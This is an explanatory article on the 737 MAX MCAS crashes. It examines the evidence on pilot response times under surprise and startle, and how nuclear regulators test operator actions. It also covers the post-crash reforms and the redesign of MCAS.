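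Maintenance failed too. The replacement sensor was misaligned by about 21 degrees, possibly because a repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated it. The check mechanics make after installing a sensor should have revealed this. The engineer in Denpasar said the sensor had passed and supplied photographs as proof, but they showed a different aircraft.

The October 28 captain then wrote up the disagreeing instruments but did not mention the stick shaker or the cutout switches. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* lists that missing documentation among the nine contributing factors in the Indonesian report. The engineer in Jakarta worked from the symptoms he had been given and cleaned out the pressure lines, which could not fix an angle-of-attack sensor. The captain had also not turned back, which was unusual. Boeing had records of 27 flights between 2001 and 2018 in which a 737's stick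 shaker was active, and only five, including this one, continued to their destination.

The argument over Ethiopian 302 has been sharper. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) gives the activation of MCAS as the only probable cause. According to Flightradar24, the NTSB and its French counterpart, the BEA, took the very unusual step of publishing separate comments. The NTSB's complaint, first made public in December 2022, was that the report paid "insufficient attention to the human performance aspects of the accident" (NTSB, 2023). The NTSB held that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures of the time, and that their use of trim and thrust was among the causes. The pilots had left the engines at takeoff thrust, so the aircraft kept accelerating, which made the control column and trim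 wheel harder to move. They had also switched the trim motor back on, against the FAA's instructions. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, some people involved in the investigation thought pilot performance had played an even greater role.

These criticisms seem largely fair as an account of the flights, but they do much less to defend the safety assessment, which had predicted that crews would not make such errors. If the pilots handled the failure badly, the prediction was wrong for those pilots, and a manufacturer has to build for the pilots who will actually fly the aircraft. The NTSB noted in 2019 that experts generally agree that systems should be designed to limit the consequences of any human error. It also cited the 2002 study by the FAA and industry, which called for aircraft that better tolerate operators' errors, especially wrong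 responses to a malfunction. An investigator can therefore criticize a crew's use of thrust and also object to a design that needed them to get it right, as the NTSB did.

The crews came from two airlines on two continents, so it is hard to defend the assessment by arguing that they were exceptionally weak. Even the captain of the successful crew needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds, although he knew about the new sensor and worked out which display to trust. He also had the help of a third pilot, which Boeing could not count on because airlines normally fly the 737 with two. On October 28, the third pilot noticed the dive while the captain was reaching for a checklist. The captain later asked the same pilot to watch the flight path, listen to the radio and make sure that the crew skipped no checklist items.

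### Relying on pilots again after the first crash

On November 7, 2018, nine days after Lion Air 610 crashed, the FAA issued an emergency directive to MAX operators. According to the NTSB, it expanded the runaway stabilizer procedure in the flight manual. The additions included a description of the possible effects of a false angle-of-attack reading, such as nose-down forces that build up as the trim commands repeat, and an instruction to set the stabilizer trim switches to CUTOUT and leave them there. MCAS remained unchanged while Boeing worked on new software, so protection against a single bad sensor still depended on pilots recognizing the problem in time.

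The directive may have helped the Ethiopian crew recognize the problem, since they reached the cutout switches much sooner than the October 28 crew. However, their aircraft was out of trim when they got there. The directive included using the electric trim to relieve the column forces before cutting off the motor, but only as an option in a note.

The FAA's December 2018 risk analysis, which forecast about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, made a similar assumption about pilots. According to the House Committee, it assumed that 99 crews in 100 would follow the directive and respond successfully to the alarms within 10 seconds. That figure was a guess about what a warning would achieve, and the flight data then available did not support it, although the FAA could reasonably expect crews to do better once warned. Neither of the two crews who had met the fault trimmed before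 the first MCAS command ended, about 10 seconds after it began. One crew took minutes to use the cutout switches, and the other never used them.

Under the forecast, a second crash soon after the first was also unlikely. The forecast was for 15 crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years, or about one a year for every 10,000 aircraft. Roughly 250 MAX aircraft were in service when Lion Air 610 crashed, and at that rate a fleet of that size would have one crash in nearly 40 years. Ethiopian 302 crashed a little over four months after Lion Air 610. A single early crash could have been bad luck, and the forecast depended on how often sensors fail as well as on how pilots respond. But Ethiopian 302 was the first test of the forecast's assumption about pilots since the FAA's warning, and its crew took 12 seconds to begin trimming.

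## How surprise changes response time

The Ethiopian crew took 12 seconds to begin trimming. In that time they had to recognize what was wrong, choose a response and start to carry it out, and pilots can lose time at any of these steps. Surprise, startle and competing alarms can each cause a delay. They often occur together, but they affect different steps, so training or design that helps with one may do little for another.

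### Where the delays arise

Surprise is a mismatch between what a person expected and what happened. Startle is a reflex to a sudden, intense stimulus, such as a loud bang. A slow drift off course may surprise a pilot without startling them, and a bang can startle a pilot who knew it was coming. According to *Startle Reflex*, an entry in the online aviation safety encyclopedia SKYbrary, surprise is common and the startle reflex is rare.

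Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, explain both effects with a model built on "frames". A frame is the linked knowledge and procedures a person uses to make sense of a situation. A pilot whose frame is a normal climb interprets every sound and instrument reading as part of one. When the readings stop fitting, the pilot has to find a frame that fits before the right procedure comes to mind. This takes deliberate effort, so surprise mainly delays recognition. Surprise can also lead to a wrong response, because a pilot who settles on the wrong frame may carry out the wrong procedure without hesitation.

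Startle begins with a reflex that lasts about a tenth of a second, in which people blink and hunch their shoulders. If the threat continues, stress follows. In the model, stress impairs both reasoning and the control of movement, so people may choose a response more slowly and carry it out more clumsily. Stress can also prolong surprise, because people need that reasoning to find a new frame. EASA, the European aviation safety regulator, warns that startled or surprised pilots may drop well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind.

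Landman and colleagues do not treat competing alarms as a separate cause, but the idea of frames helps explain the alarms' effect. Alarms can point to the wrong frame. The Lion Air captains' first alarms suggested an airspeed problem, so they had to abandon a reasonable diagnosis before they could reach the right one. Alarms also delay the choice of a response when each has its own checklist, and they delay action because a pilot cannot work through two checklists at once.

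### Familiar emergencies in unfamiliar form

Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams published an experiment in 2013 that isolates the effect of unfamiliarity fairly well. They put 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and gave them emergencies in the form they knew from training, and all 18 responded correctly. They then presented the same emergencies in circumstances that training did not normally include. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, the pilots now "frequently struggled or made critical errors". They had evidently learned the responses, but not how to recognize when to use them.

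Landman and colleagues point out that Casner's team did not report checking whether the pilots had been surprised. Their own experiment included that check. They gave 20 airline pilots, with an average of about 7,000 flight hours, the same aerodynamic stall twice in a moving simulator. (In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and the pilot recovers by pushing the nose down.) The researchers warned the pilots before one of the stalls. Before the other, they told the pilots that the experiment had moved on to illusions of motion, then drew their eyes away from the instruments by asking them to rate how sick they felt on a scale beside the throttles. Half the pilots got the surprise first.

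The researchers checked four steps of the recovery procedure, which every pilot had just practiced. Of the 20 pilots, six completed as many steps when surprised as when forewarned and 14 completed fewer, including five who completed three fewer. One pilot said he "had to think for a moment and regain control". All of them still recovered without a dramatic loss of height. The pilots also rated the surprise stall as more startling, so the experiment does not completely separate the effects of surprise and startle. The distraction probably affected response times, so the experiment is better evidence of whether pilots respond correctly than of how quickly they respond.

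Pilots did even worse before they had practiced it. Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues (2014), in *An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training*, tested 45 airline pilots qualified on the 737 in a 737-800 simulator. The researchers briefed the pilots on the stall recovery procedure and asked them to fly an approach, supposedly to get used to the simulator. At about 2,100 feet, the researchers added a tailwind that reached 74 knots within five seconds, and the aircraft stalled. All 45 pilots recovered, but only 10 followed the procedure fully, and only 19 took its most important step, holding the nose down until the stick shaker stopped. One pilot rolled to 90 degrees, and one lost nearly 1,700 feet.

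After practice, when the same pilots knew a stall was coming, their average performance met the instructors' standard. Because practice and warning came together, the study cannot show how much each helped.

Pilots can also have trouble with memorized procedures when they are not startled and have time to think. *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023), a review for the FAA, describes a 2005 study by Au, who seated 16 Boeing 737 pilots from major airlines in front of a poster of the cockpit. Au described the signs of five failures, including a runaway stabilizer, and asked the pilots to respond as they would in flight. Au had told them the study was about alert design so that they would not study the procedures beforehand.

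The pilots struggled to identify the causes and choose the right procedures. They left out steps, added steps or performed them in the wrong order. A poster gives no sense of motion or force, which may have made the failures harder to identify. But Au found that airline pilots study their memorized steps only before a proficiency check, usually every 6 or 12 months. According to Chandra and colleagues, one airline's runaway stabilizer checklist for the previous generation of 737s had 10 steps to memorize, and FAA guidance from 2017 recommends no more than three. These findings only weakly support Boeing's assumption that crews would follow memorized procedures.

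### How much startle slows thinking

Researchers have found it harder to measure the effect of startle. In *A Flight Simulator Study of the Impairment Effects of Startle on Pilots*, Martin, Murray and colleagues (2016) startled pilots in a 737 simulator and found that the startle considerably impaired the thinking of about a third of them. Most of the pilots coped, so an average over the whole group would hide the impairment.

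Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, measured the effect more finely. They had 26 professional pilots each fly eight short flights in a simulated light aircraft with two propellers. While flying, the pilots listened to numbers and pressed a button once for an odd number and twice for an even one. If they took longer to respond than in a test on the runway, flying was presumably taking up more of their attention. After each flight, the pilots rated their startle and their surprise, each from 1 to 5.

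Each extra point of startle slowed the button press by 49 milliseconds, after the researchers allowed for differences between pilots and between flights. They detected no separate effect of surprise, and suggest that their events may have been too simple to require much reframing. They also mention a recent laboratory study in which startle did not harm performance and slightly improved it on demanding tasks.

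Forty-nine milliseconds is far less than the roughly 8 seconds by which the Ethiopian crew exceeded Boeing's assumed response time. The two figures measure different things, because pressing a button for an odd number requires no diagnosis. Still, the result suggests that startle alone is unlikely to explain delays of many seconds.

One of the eight flights resembled what the MAX crews faced before MCAS activated. A bird struck the angle-of-attack sensor just after takeoff, setting off a false stall warning and a stick shaker that did not stop. The aircraft still flew normally, so the pilots did not have to do anything, but they answered the numbers 0.29 seconds more slowly than on the runway. In an ordinary takeoff, they answered 0.13 seconds more slowly than on the runway. They also rated this flight the most surprising of the eight.

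Once Chen and colleagues accounted for the pilots' startle and surprise ratings, the false stall warning was no longer clearly different from an ordinary takeoff. But it slowed pilots for the whole 28 seconds of measurement, while the effect of a lightning strike or a blank display faded within seconds. The researchers think the continuing noise may be the reason. On the MCAS flights, the stick shaker continued for minutes.

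### Alarms that help and alarms that compete

A good alarm can greatly shorten response time. In *Test Pilot and Airline Pilot Differences in Facing Unexpected Events*, Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023) had eight test pilots and eight airline pilots handle three emergencies in an Airbus A320 simulator. All 16 had served as captains on the A320.

| Emergency | Warning | Pilot action that stopped the clock | Test pilots, mean | Airline pilots, mean |
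|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind shear after takeoff | Flashing light and spoken warning | Pushing the throttles fully forward | 4.0 seconds | 4.1 seconds |
| Jammed stabilizer | Message and tone | Pressing the trim control | 5.5 seconds | 4.9 seconds |
| Blocked airspeed sensors | None | Leveling the aircraft | 23.4 seconds | 42.6 seconds |

The rows differ partly because of what was timed. Leveling an aircraft takes longer than pressing a switch, so the 42.6 seconds include some flying as well as the time it took to notice the problem. The 19-second gap between test pilots and airline pilots is more informative because the researchers timed both groups in the same way. The two groups responded about equally fast when a warning identified the problem, but the test pilots were much quicker when pilots had to discover it themselves. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to experience, since test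 pilots regularly fly aircraft in unusual and uncertain conditions.

This matters for a manufacturer that uses test pilots to judge how airline crews will respond. Test pilots may be reasonable stand-ins when a fault has a clear warning, but when pilots have to work out the fault themselves, test pilots could make the response look much faster than it will be in service. Pilots had to work out a false MCAS command, because none of the alarms on the MAX identified it. The mean of about four seconds in the wind shear test, close to what Boeing assumed, came from pilots who heard a voice warning that named the hazard. The jammed stabilizer is a poor comparison with a false MCAS command, because it had stopped moving and the A320 displayed a message about it.

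The averages are rough because each group had only eight pilots. One instructor supported all the pilots from the other seat. The pilots also knew that unexpected events were coming, which probably made them respond faster than they would on an ordinary flight.

Alarms for other problems have the opposite effect if they lead pilots to the wrong procedure. Chandra and colleagues summarize 1979 work for the US Air Force in which Hopf-Weichel and colleagues sorted emergencies by how clear their signs are. Pilots can drill the response to a single fault with distinctive signs until it is immediate. But drills cannot cover every combination of ambiguous signs or overlapping faults, so in those cases pilots have to work out which procedure applies. A false MCAS command had fairly clear signs in Boeing's simulator tests, but in service it came with signs of several other problems.

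None of these experiments reproduces that combination. Measuring how much the alarms contributed would require comparing crews given only a false MCAS command with crews given the same command plus the stick shaker and the speed and altitude alerts.

### How long pilots took to stop runaway trim

The experiments closest to the MCAS fault are about 20 years older than the MAX. Beringer and Harris (1997), in *Automation in General Aviation*, studied private and commercial pilots in a simulated Piper Malibu, a small single-propeller aircraft. The study, done for the FAA, aimed to compare pilots' responses to autopilot faults with the three-second response time used in certification. JATR later found no studies behind that figure. Beringer and Harris had heard that it came from observations of airline pilots at an Air Force base in the 1960s, but they could cite only a personal communication.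 Chandra and colleagues describe the Beringer and Harris study as one of the few they found that measured response times.

In the first experiment, 29 pilots flew a route with the autopilot on while the researchers introduced faults every 13 to 15 minutes. One fault made the trim run away nose-up. In the second experiment, 24 pilots faced a nose-down runaway and an abrupt, uncommanded roll. The autopilot at first counteracted the runaway trim, which hid the fault. Holding down a switch on the control wheel stopped the runaway temporarily, but the pilot had to pull a circuit breaker to stop it for good.

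| Fault | Response | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt roll | Disconnecting the autopilot | 3.1 seconds | 7.3 seconds |
| Runaway trim, nose-up | First action of any kind | 6.9 seconds | 10.5 seconds |
| Runaway trim, nose-up | Pulling the circuit breaker | 23.5 seconds | 35.4 seconds |
| Runaway trim, nose-down | First action of any kind | 6.1 seconds | 12.2 seconds |
| Runaway trim, nose-down | Pulling the circuit breaker | 16.1 seconds | 36.4 seconds |

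The four-second assumption was fairly accurate for the roll, which pilots could hardly miss. Beringer and Harris concluded that the existing guidance was adequate for faults that accelerate the aircraft sharply or need only a simple response. But four seconds was much too short for runaway trim. About a quarter of the pilots took 10 seconds or more to respond to the nose-down runaway, and 13 of the 24 either exceeded the aircraft's speed limit or came so close to the ground that the researchers froze the simulator.

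A warning tone made no detectable difference. Seven of the failed recoveries happened with the tone and six without it. In the first experiment, two pilots had never heard the tone, possibly because of high-frequency hearing loss.

The table also shows that a pilot's first action can reveal little about the outcome. Most pilots began by disconnecting the autopilot, which is sensible but did not cure the trim fault, and typically took at least 10 seconds more to pull the circuit breaker. With the nose-up fault, only three of 25 pilots gave the best response, which was to hold the switch down and then pull the breaker. The MAX crews similarly pulled the column back promptly but took longer to trim. In 1986, the Flight Safety Foundation found the same pattern with ground proximity warnings. Pilots reacted within about five seconds but often pulled up too gently to have survived, as Chandra and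 colleagues report.

These times do not transfer directly to the 737. The pilots flew alone in a small aircraft, and the simulator did not move, so they could not feel the nose drop. The simulated autopilot stayed on during the runaway, although the real one would have disconnected. These conditions probably made the responses slower than an airline crew's would be. But the pilots had no stick shaker to distract them, and after the first fault they had good reason to expect others.

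### Why the slowest responses matter most

In the roll test, the mean time to disconnect the autopilot was more than twice the median because a few pilots were very slow. Nearly 80% disconnected it within five seconds, but the slowest took 42.8 seconds. Safety assessors have to be especially concerned with slow responses like this, since responding in two seconds instead of three makes a crew no safer.

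As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 crews on each of two aircraft types face a fault that becomes unrecoverable after 20 seconds. On type A, every crew responds in 6 seconds. On type B, 990 crews respond in 4 seconds and 10 take 60 seconds.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Median response | 6 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Mean response | 6 seconds | 4.56 seconds |
| Crews that respond too late | 0 | 10 |

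Type B's crews are faster by either average, but type B loses 10 aircraft and type A loses none. After the first MAX crash, the FAA's analysts assumed the same failure rate as type B's, one crew in 100. An assessment that used a typical response time of four seconds would miss those 10 crews.

Surprise makes response times vary more. According to Zheng and colleagues, Casner's team found little variation between pilots when an emergency came in a familiar form, but pilots struggled and made errors when it was unfamiliar. A manufacturer that tests pilots only on clear, expected faults will therefore tend to see few of the slow responses it most needs to know about.

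Small experiments are also unlikely to reveal them. If one crew in 100 is dangerously slow, an experiment with 24 crews has a 79% chance of including no slow crew (0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.79). The standard for a serious failure can be far stricter. In the earlier single-sensor example, crews had to respond correctly 9,999 times out of 10,000. To show this with 95% confidence from tests alone, a manufacturer would have to test about 30,000 crews without a failure. After their first experiment, Beringer and Harris suggested lengthening the delay in certification tests to cover at least 75% of pilots for some faults. That would be more realistic than three seconds but would still leave out as many as one pilot in four.

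Researchers also cannot easily combine the results of these small experiments statistically, because the experiments used different aircraft, faults and definitions of a response. In an FAA-funded review, *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) concluded that a formal meta-analysis of this kind was not possible.

### Records of real flights

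Accident and incident reports describe real events rather than simulated ones, but they are a biased sample. Chandra and colleagues describe a study by Burian and Barshi of 107 reports of abnormal or emergency situations, most of them from pilots. Crews had handled only about a quarter of the situations well. They usually managed the emergencies they had trained for but were often poorly prepared for others. Pilots may be less likely to report a fault that they dealt with easily, so the share of all such situations that crews handle well could be higher.

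MITRE, a nonprofit that runs a research center for the FAA, avoided this problem by starting with flights instead of reports. Its researchers searched data from 30 million flights over five years for stalls and for cases in which two aircraft came too close together, according to McCollum's *First-Time Measures of Pilot Performance Have Potential to Transform Aviation Safety*. This left 16,000 flight records. Onboard recorders had logged the alerts and the pilots' control inputs, so the team could time each step of a recovery and check whether the crew had performed the steps in the right order. The team also compared the time the crew took with the time available before an accident, and from this calculated the probability that a crew would fail, either by making a mistake or by running out of time.

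The MCAS assessment lacked that probability, and 16,000 records are enough to include responses that a simulator study would probably miss. However, McCollum's article does not give response times or error rates. The team also studied events with an established warning and recovery procedure, so its results are weak evidence of how crews respond to a fault they have never heard of. The only recorded responses to false MCAS commands in airline service come from the three flights in 2018 and 2019.

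## When a safety case may rely on a person

Every airliner depends on its pilots to handle some failures, so manufacturers need a way to decide which ones. That decision belongs in the safety case, the argument and evidence that a system is safe enough to use. A safety case can reasonably credit a human action if four conditions hold:

- The failure produces signs that the person will notice.
- The signs lead the person to the right response, which they know from training or can find in a procedure.
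- The person has working controls, the strength and authority to use them, and no other duty that gets in the way.
- Even people who are slow but competent can finish in time.

The last condition can be written as an inequality:

*available time ≥ margin × (response time + completion time)*

Available time runs from the first sign of the failure until nobody can prevent the harm. Completion time runs from the start of the corrective action until it takes effect. The margin is a number greater than 1 that allows for people slower than those the manufacturer timed and for conditions the test left out.

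Suppose a tank will overflow in 20 minutes. In a drill, a crew takes 3 minutes to respond and 4 to close the right valve. If the safety case doubles that total for margin, it has to allow 14 minutes, so it can rely on the crew to prevent the overflow. If the tank would overflow in 10 minutes, the safety case can't rely on them, even though the crew in the drill finished in 7.

Satisfying the inequality gives little assurance unless the other conditions also hold, because someone who misreads the signs may never begin the right action, however much time they have.

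Completion time is easy to overlook, and it was long for MCAS. A pilot who starts trimming four seconds into a false command has to undo 1.08 degrees of stabilizer movement. This takes 5.4 seconds with the flaps up, because the pilots' switches then move the stabilizer at 0.2 degrees a second, more slowly than MCAS did. Undoing a full 2.5-degree command takes 12.5 seconds.

### MCAS and the ten-second limit

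Boeing's engineers recorded that a runaway stabilizer in a wind-up turn became catastrophic if the pilot took more than ten seconds to react. This limit covers only the reaction, so the calculation leaves out completion time, and the margin is at most ten seconds divided by the response time. A result below 1 means the response came too late.

| Response | Time | Largest margin within 10 seconds |
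|---|---|---|
| Faster test pilot in Boeing's 2012 simulator session | About 4 seconds | 2.5 |
| Median first action on a nose-down runaway, Beringer and Harris | 6.1 seconds | 1.6 |
| Slower test pilot in the 2012 session | More than 10 seconds | Below 1 |
| First nose-up trim, Lion Air 610 | About 11 seconds | 0.9 |
| First nose-up trim, Ethiopian 302 | About 12 seconds | 0.8 |

The assumption passes comfortably only if the faster of two test pilots represents all pilots. A margin of 2 would have required a limit of about 12 seconds for the pilots in Beringer and Harris's light-aircraft simulator.

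The comparison with the accident flights is rough, because Boeing's ten-second limit came from a demanding maneuver outside routine service. Both crews kept flying for minutes after missing it. However, in December 2018 the FAA's analysts also used ten seconds when they estimated the risk to ordinary airline flights.

MCAS fell furthest short on the second condition. The crews noticed that something was wrong and pulled back on the column within seconds, and their trim switches worked. But the signs fit unreliable airspeed or the Speed Trim System as well as they fit a runaway stabilizer.

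### How nuclear regulators test operator actions

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) turned conditions like these into a formal test after power plants began relying on people instead of fire protection. According to the NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007), a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 damaged the cables of both safety equipment and its backup. The NRC then required plants to separate the two sets of cables, for example with a barrier that could withstand fire for three hours.

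In the early 1990s, a widely used barrier material turned out not to last as long as it should. Some plants planned to send operators to work valves and switches by hand instead of replacing the material or separating the equipment, and they did not ask the NRC to approve this. In 2002, an industry representative told the NRC that the practice was widespread.

The NRC accepted that such actions could be safe in some circumstances, and it wrote criteria for judging them. It began to put the criteria into a regulation but stopped because this would not have reduced the number of plants asking for exemptions. The criteria became a reference for the staff who review those requests.

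#### Feasible and reliable actions

The NRC calls an action feasible if people can perform it in the available time, and reliable if different crews can perform it repeatedly under varying conditions with a high success rate. In its example, an action that succeeds in one attempt out of three is feasible but not necessarily reliable.

In Boeing's 2012 session, one of two test pilots responded in time, so the response was feasible. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA treated this feasible response as a reliable one. It looked at the crew that had landed the same aircraft the night before and concluded that "an average crew with no prior awareness could sort out the failure scenario". But that was one success, by a crew with a third pilot in the cockpit, and the next crew had failed.

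#### Demonstrations and margins

A plant shows that an action is feasible by timing a crew performing it. The NRC wants an established crew chosen at random. An expert panel that advised the NRC in 2004 warned plants not to pick the most recently trained crew or let the crew prepare. The panel also wanted operators to start as far away as they reasonably might be, and to wear breathing apparatus if they would probably need it in a fire. It said a plant should not credit an action if smoke could seriously reduce visibility.

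Boeing's simulator tests of a false MCAS command would have had trouble meeting this standard, because they left out the stick shaker and the other alerts.

The NRC also checks whether operators have the instruments to diagnose a fault. For example, if a valve closes by itself and causes the level to fall in the pressurizer, the tank that controls a reactor's coolant pressure, operators may need to know which valve closed. The person who performs the action must not also be fighting the fire.

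Even a good drill omits problems that might occur in a real fire, such as a locked door, a stiff handwheel, or a mistake that someone has to correct. The six panel members estimated how much time such problems would add. In one scenario, two operators needed 24 minutes in a drill to protect a cooling system, and the members' estimates for a real fire ranged from 28 to 46 minutes. In a harder scenario, the drill took 32 minutes, and the members added 11 to 28 minutes.

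The panel settled on a margin of at least 2, meaning the available time should be at least double the time in the drill. The NRC published this as an illustration and does not require it in every case. The panel based the figure on expert judgment and did not time crews in real fires. But it explained what the margin was meant to cover, which the FAA had not done for its three-second figure.

#### Minimum times for operators

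The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) gave designers a test for whether operators could perform an action or an automatic system had to do it. The society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994) specifies times that a design has to meet before its safety analysis can rely on operators.

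These times are minimums that designers must allow, and ANS expected operators to act faster in practice. A plant designer who follows ANS therefore gives a slow operator some protection. Boeing used the four-second minimum as a prediction, which left no allowance for a slow pilot.

ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) widened the standard to include how plants should validate, track and document the times they rely on. ANS reaffirmed that edition in October 2024.

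The recommended period is longer in the UK. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Early initiation of safety systems* advises inspectors that safety systems should keep a plant within safe limits for about 30 minutes without relying on operators.

Pilots don't have 30 minutes to stop a sudden roll, so aviation could not simply copy these figures. The inequality still applies when the times are in seconds, but the margin for error is much smaller. The NRC already treats tens of minutes as short, and warns that its criteria may not be enough to decide cases where the action is also complicated.

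#### Operators compared with automatic controls

In 1982, NRC staff estimated what plants would gain by automating more of their operators' emergency actions. According to NRC's *Item B-17*, they assumed that trained operators would fail about once in 100 attempts in the stressful early period of an emergency and once in 1,000 later, while automatic controls would fail about once in 10,000. The assumptions were rough, and the staff called the uncertainties very large.

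The FAA's analysts assumed the same failure rate, one in 100, for pilots facing a false MCAS command. To meet the catastrophic limit in the earlier single-sensor example, pilots would have to be as dependable as the NRC assumed automatic controls to be.

The NRC closed the issue in 2000 with no new requirements, having judged that better training, simulators and emergency procedures had dealt with the concern. For plants already running, it had chosen to improve the human response rather than require more automation.

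NRC guidance does, however, call for a human factors review when a modification, such as replacing an automatic action with a manual one, changes operators' tasks or timing and could affect safety. Boeing's 2016 change to MCAS similarly made safety depend more on how quickly pilots responded.

### Reforms after the MAX crashes

The NTSB (2019) sent the FAA seven recommendations after the second crash, numbered A-19-10 to A-19-16. The FAA commented on them in November 2020, when it cleared the MAX to fly again.

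| Recommendation | What the NTSB asked the FAA to do | FAA comment, November 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| A-19-10 | Make Boeing reassess the MAX with every alert a failure might set off, and change the design, procedures or training where needed | It had reviewed Boeing's new assessments and evaluated the revised procedures |
| A-19-11 | Require the same for other large US-certified aircraft | It was developing a plan |
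| A-19-12 | Encourage foreign regulators to consider doing likewise | It was developing a plan |
| A-19-13 | Develop methods for validating assumptions about how pilots recognize and respond to serious failures | It would consider this in a plan for research and possible rule changes |
| A-19-14 | Put those methods into its rules and re-examine the assumptions its guidance allows | Same as for A-19-13 |
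| A-19-15 | Develop standards for systems that tell pilots which problem comes first | Same as for A-19-13 |
| A-19-16 | Require those systems on large aircraft | Same as for A-19-13 |

The FAA had therefore acted on the MAX itself but had only begun to plan for other aircraft. A-19-13 is the most fundamental recommendation, because without a way to validate assumptions about pilots, a manufacturer could repeat Boeing's mistake with a different system.

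Congress addressed the same problem in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Kathy Abbott, the FAA's chief adviser on flight deck human factors, summarized section 119(b) of the Act in *FAA Human Factors and Systems Safety Activities* (2021). The section bars the FAA from certifying a new or modified airplane unless the manufacturer has "accounted for realistic assumptions regarding the time for pilot responses" to abnormal conditions. But this ban takes effect only after the FAA has issued the regulations that the Act requires.

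A safety case also needs a method for judging whether an assumed human response is "realistic." When Abbott spoke in February 2021, the FAA was only starting to review the literature on how quickly pilots respond to alerts. Later reviews by Hancock and colleagues and by Chandra and colleagues found little evidence to rely on.

In section 119(c), Congress told the FAA to start an expert review of these assumptions within 30 days. The experts were to consider how long pilots take to respond when a failure sets off several, possibly conflicting, warnings, and how pilots' training and skill differ around the world. These instructions closely match the weaknesses in Boeing's assessment.

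More than two years later, the General Aviation Manufacturers Association's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023) reported that there was still no guidance on how to validate the assumptions about crews in a functional hazard assessment. A-19-13 was meant to close much the same gap. The association's human factors specialists wrote the report after it asked them to review the recommendations that followed the crashes.

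The group proposed that the industry itself create a method. Manufacturers would record each assumption about how a crew will respond and test it with representative pilots, both alone and together with the other effects of the failure. They would study an assumption more thoroughly when the crew's task was more critical. An assumption that other engineers could trace would also be harder to overlook than Boeing's ten-second result was.

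Manufacturers would still write the method and check their own assumptions, so regulators would need to see the results as well as the summary. Abbott described a further check, suggested by a committee that the US Department of Transportation appointed, in which airlines would watch for early signs in service that the assumptions are wrong. That could reveal slow responses that a small simulator study would miss.

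Regulators had started to revise their guidance by then. GAMA lists a 2022 memo from EASA on human factors in hazard assessments, and drafts from both EASA and the FAA late that year. In June 2026, the FAA proposed a broad revision of its certification rules for large aircraft. It calls the proposal deregulatory and expects it to lower costs while maintaining or increasing safety. The FAA writes in its summary that the proposal would address NTSB recommendations, but it doesn't name them there or mention pilots' response times. The summary therefore doesn't show whether the proposal would change the assumptions about how pilots respond.

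### Testing the pilots or changing the system

If an assumption about how pilots will respond is doubtful, the manufacturer can test crews and improve their training and procedures until the evidence for the assumption is good enough. Alternatively, it can redesign the system so that a slow or wrong response does less harm.

In the single-sensor example, validation alone would have taken about 30,000 successful crew tests. With two independent sensors that have to agree, the design would meet the catastrophic limit even if every crew failed. The benefit is smaller if the sensors share a cause of failure, but still greater than any practical program of pilot testing could achieve.

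After the crashes, Boeing relied mainly on redesign. According to the FAA, it changed the following features:

| Change | Effect on what pilots have to do |
|---|---|
| MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and switches off if they disagree by too much | One false reading no longer causes a false command |
| MCAS can activate only once until the angle of attack has fallen again | Using the trim switches no longer leads to a new command |
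| MCAS and the Speed Trim System switch off if the stabilizer moves too far from where it started | Pilots can hold the aircraft level with the column alone |
| Each flight control computer checks the other's trim commands | The computers can stop a false command without the pilots |

Limiting the stabilizer's movement changes the inequality most. Before the limit, repeated commands eventually left the pilots unable to control the aircraft with the column, so they had to find the right response first. Now they can keep control by flying normally and have far longer to work out what went wrong. The FAA said it wanted safe flight not to depend on "the timeliness of the flightcrew" in carrying out a special procedure.

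The FAA applied the same principle to a much rarer fault. Simulator tests of the new software had raised possible failures in the flight control computers' processors and memory, and the review found one extremely remote failure that still needed a quick response from pilots. Boeing added the check between the two computers rather than argue that pilots would deal with the failure, as it might have under the old approach.

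The redesign works partly because the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS. When the system turns itself off, the pilots lose some help with the feel of the controls. FAA pilots tested the aircraft's behavior near a stall with and without the system, and confirmed that they could keep flying safely after it failed completely. Automatic shutoff would be much harder to use for a function that an aircraft cannot fly without.

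MCAS can also still operate on one sensor if the aircraft detects an electrical fault in the other sensor's circuit. If the remaining sensor then gave a false reading, MCAS could issue one command of up to 2.5 degrees. The FAA considers two such failures on the same flight extremely improbable.

Added checks can introduce new faults. During test flights of the new software, a warning light came on because the two computers were working from slightly different data, and Boeing had to revise the software again.

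Boeing and the FAA still ran a validation test. They put four airline crews in a simulator, three from the US and one from abroad, and gave each at least four of seven failure scenarios. In one, an angle-of-attack sensor broke off just after takeoff, and in another it read 40 degrees wrong. Nobody told the crews what to do. This test was much more realistic than the original one, but four crews are too few to measure how often crews fail. If one crew in 100 were dangerously slow, there would be a 96% chance that none of the four was. The test is still useful for finding confusing alerts or checklists, and the redesign made its small size less important.

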